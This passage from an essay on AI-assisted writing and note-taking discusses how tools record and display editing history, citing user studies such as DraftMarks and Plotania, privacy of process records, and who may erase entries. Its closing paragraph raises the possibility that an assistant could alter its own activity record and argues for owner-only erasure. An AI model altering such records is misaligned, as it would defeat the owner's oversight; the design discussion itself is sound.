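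The objection is correct, but moving the clutter is often worth doing, as it would be with Mara's failed model. The main problem comes later, when someone fixes a mistake in one copy and forgets the others. The analysts suggested that a new copy should be provisional until the user saves it, that its name should show which notebook it came from, and that a change to one copy could carry over to related copies.

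### Whether anyone looks at the history

Only two of the 12 analysts opened the notebook tool's browser of old versions. The session was short, and several of the others thought they might use the browser in longer projects. But two expected never to use it, because it collects versions only when someone reruns the same cell, and they preferred to copy old code into a new cell and edit it there. People probably won't use a history that records their work in a form they don't recognise.

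Showing a text's history where people are already reading may help. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) shows traces of AI use inside the finished text as familiar marks from paper. Masking tape covers text that a model wrote, and if the writer prompted the model repeatedly, the reader can peel back the top layer to see an earlier version. Eraser crumbs show where the writer revised heavily.

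The researchers gave 70 people either this display or a plain one that showed the essay beside the full chat history. People with the marks understood the writing process better and found it more transparent. The others had all the information they needed in the chat history, but had to connect it to the essay themselves. However, the participants were assessing how someone else had written an essay, so they had a reason to look that Mara doesn't have.

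If the assistant left a small mark like this in `notes.md` wherever it removed a line, she might come across it while reading, without first having to remember that the line existed. Nobody has tested this for deletions from people's own notes. The marks would also clutter the page slightly, and some users would ask the assistant to remove them.

### Who else can read the record

A complete history of someone's thinking contains things they never meant to show anyone, such as abandoned arguments, clumsy questions to a model and doubts about their own results, but they may still value having the record themselves. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) describes an early record-keeping tool that stored a writer's prompts and highlighted the model's influence on the text, and reports that writers valued seeing that influence.

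Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Plotania*, found that clearly attributing text to the AI made writers more aware of its contributions, but also made them anxious about their identity and led them to use the AI less. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) warns that tools built for auditing may invite undue scrutiny. In interviews with 21 readers for DraftMarks, teachers preferred detailed traces, while academic reviewers wanted very little about the process and more about the intellectual contribution.

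Code records raise the same problem less visibly. An Agent Trace record can link to the whole conversation behind a few lines of code, so a programmer who publishes a project might also publish the link. Whether strangers can open it depends on the service that stores the conversation.

These are good reasons to restrict who can see a history, but they don't show that people shouldn't keep one. The same section of the federal rules that requires audit trails also requires companies to limit access to authorised people. For personal notes, the history could stay on the owner's computer, and the owner could choose what to export.

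The owner also needs a way to permanently erase something, such as a password or the name of a person who spoke in confidence. A record that nobody can alter would prevent this, but the record offers little protection from the assistant if the assistant can alter it. So only the owner should be able to erase anything, through a command that the assistant can't run.
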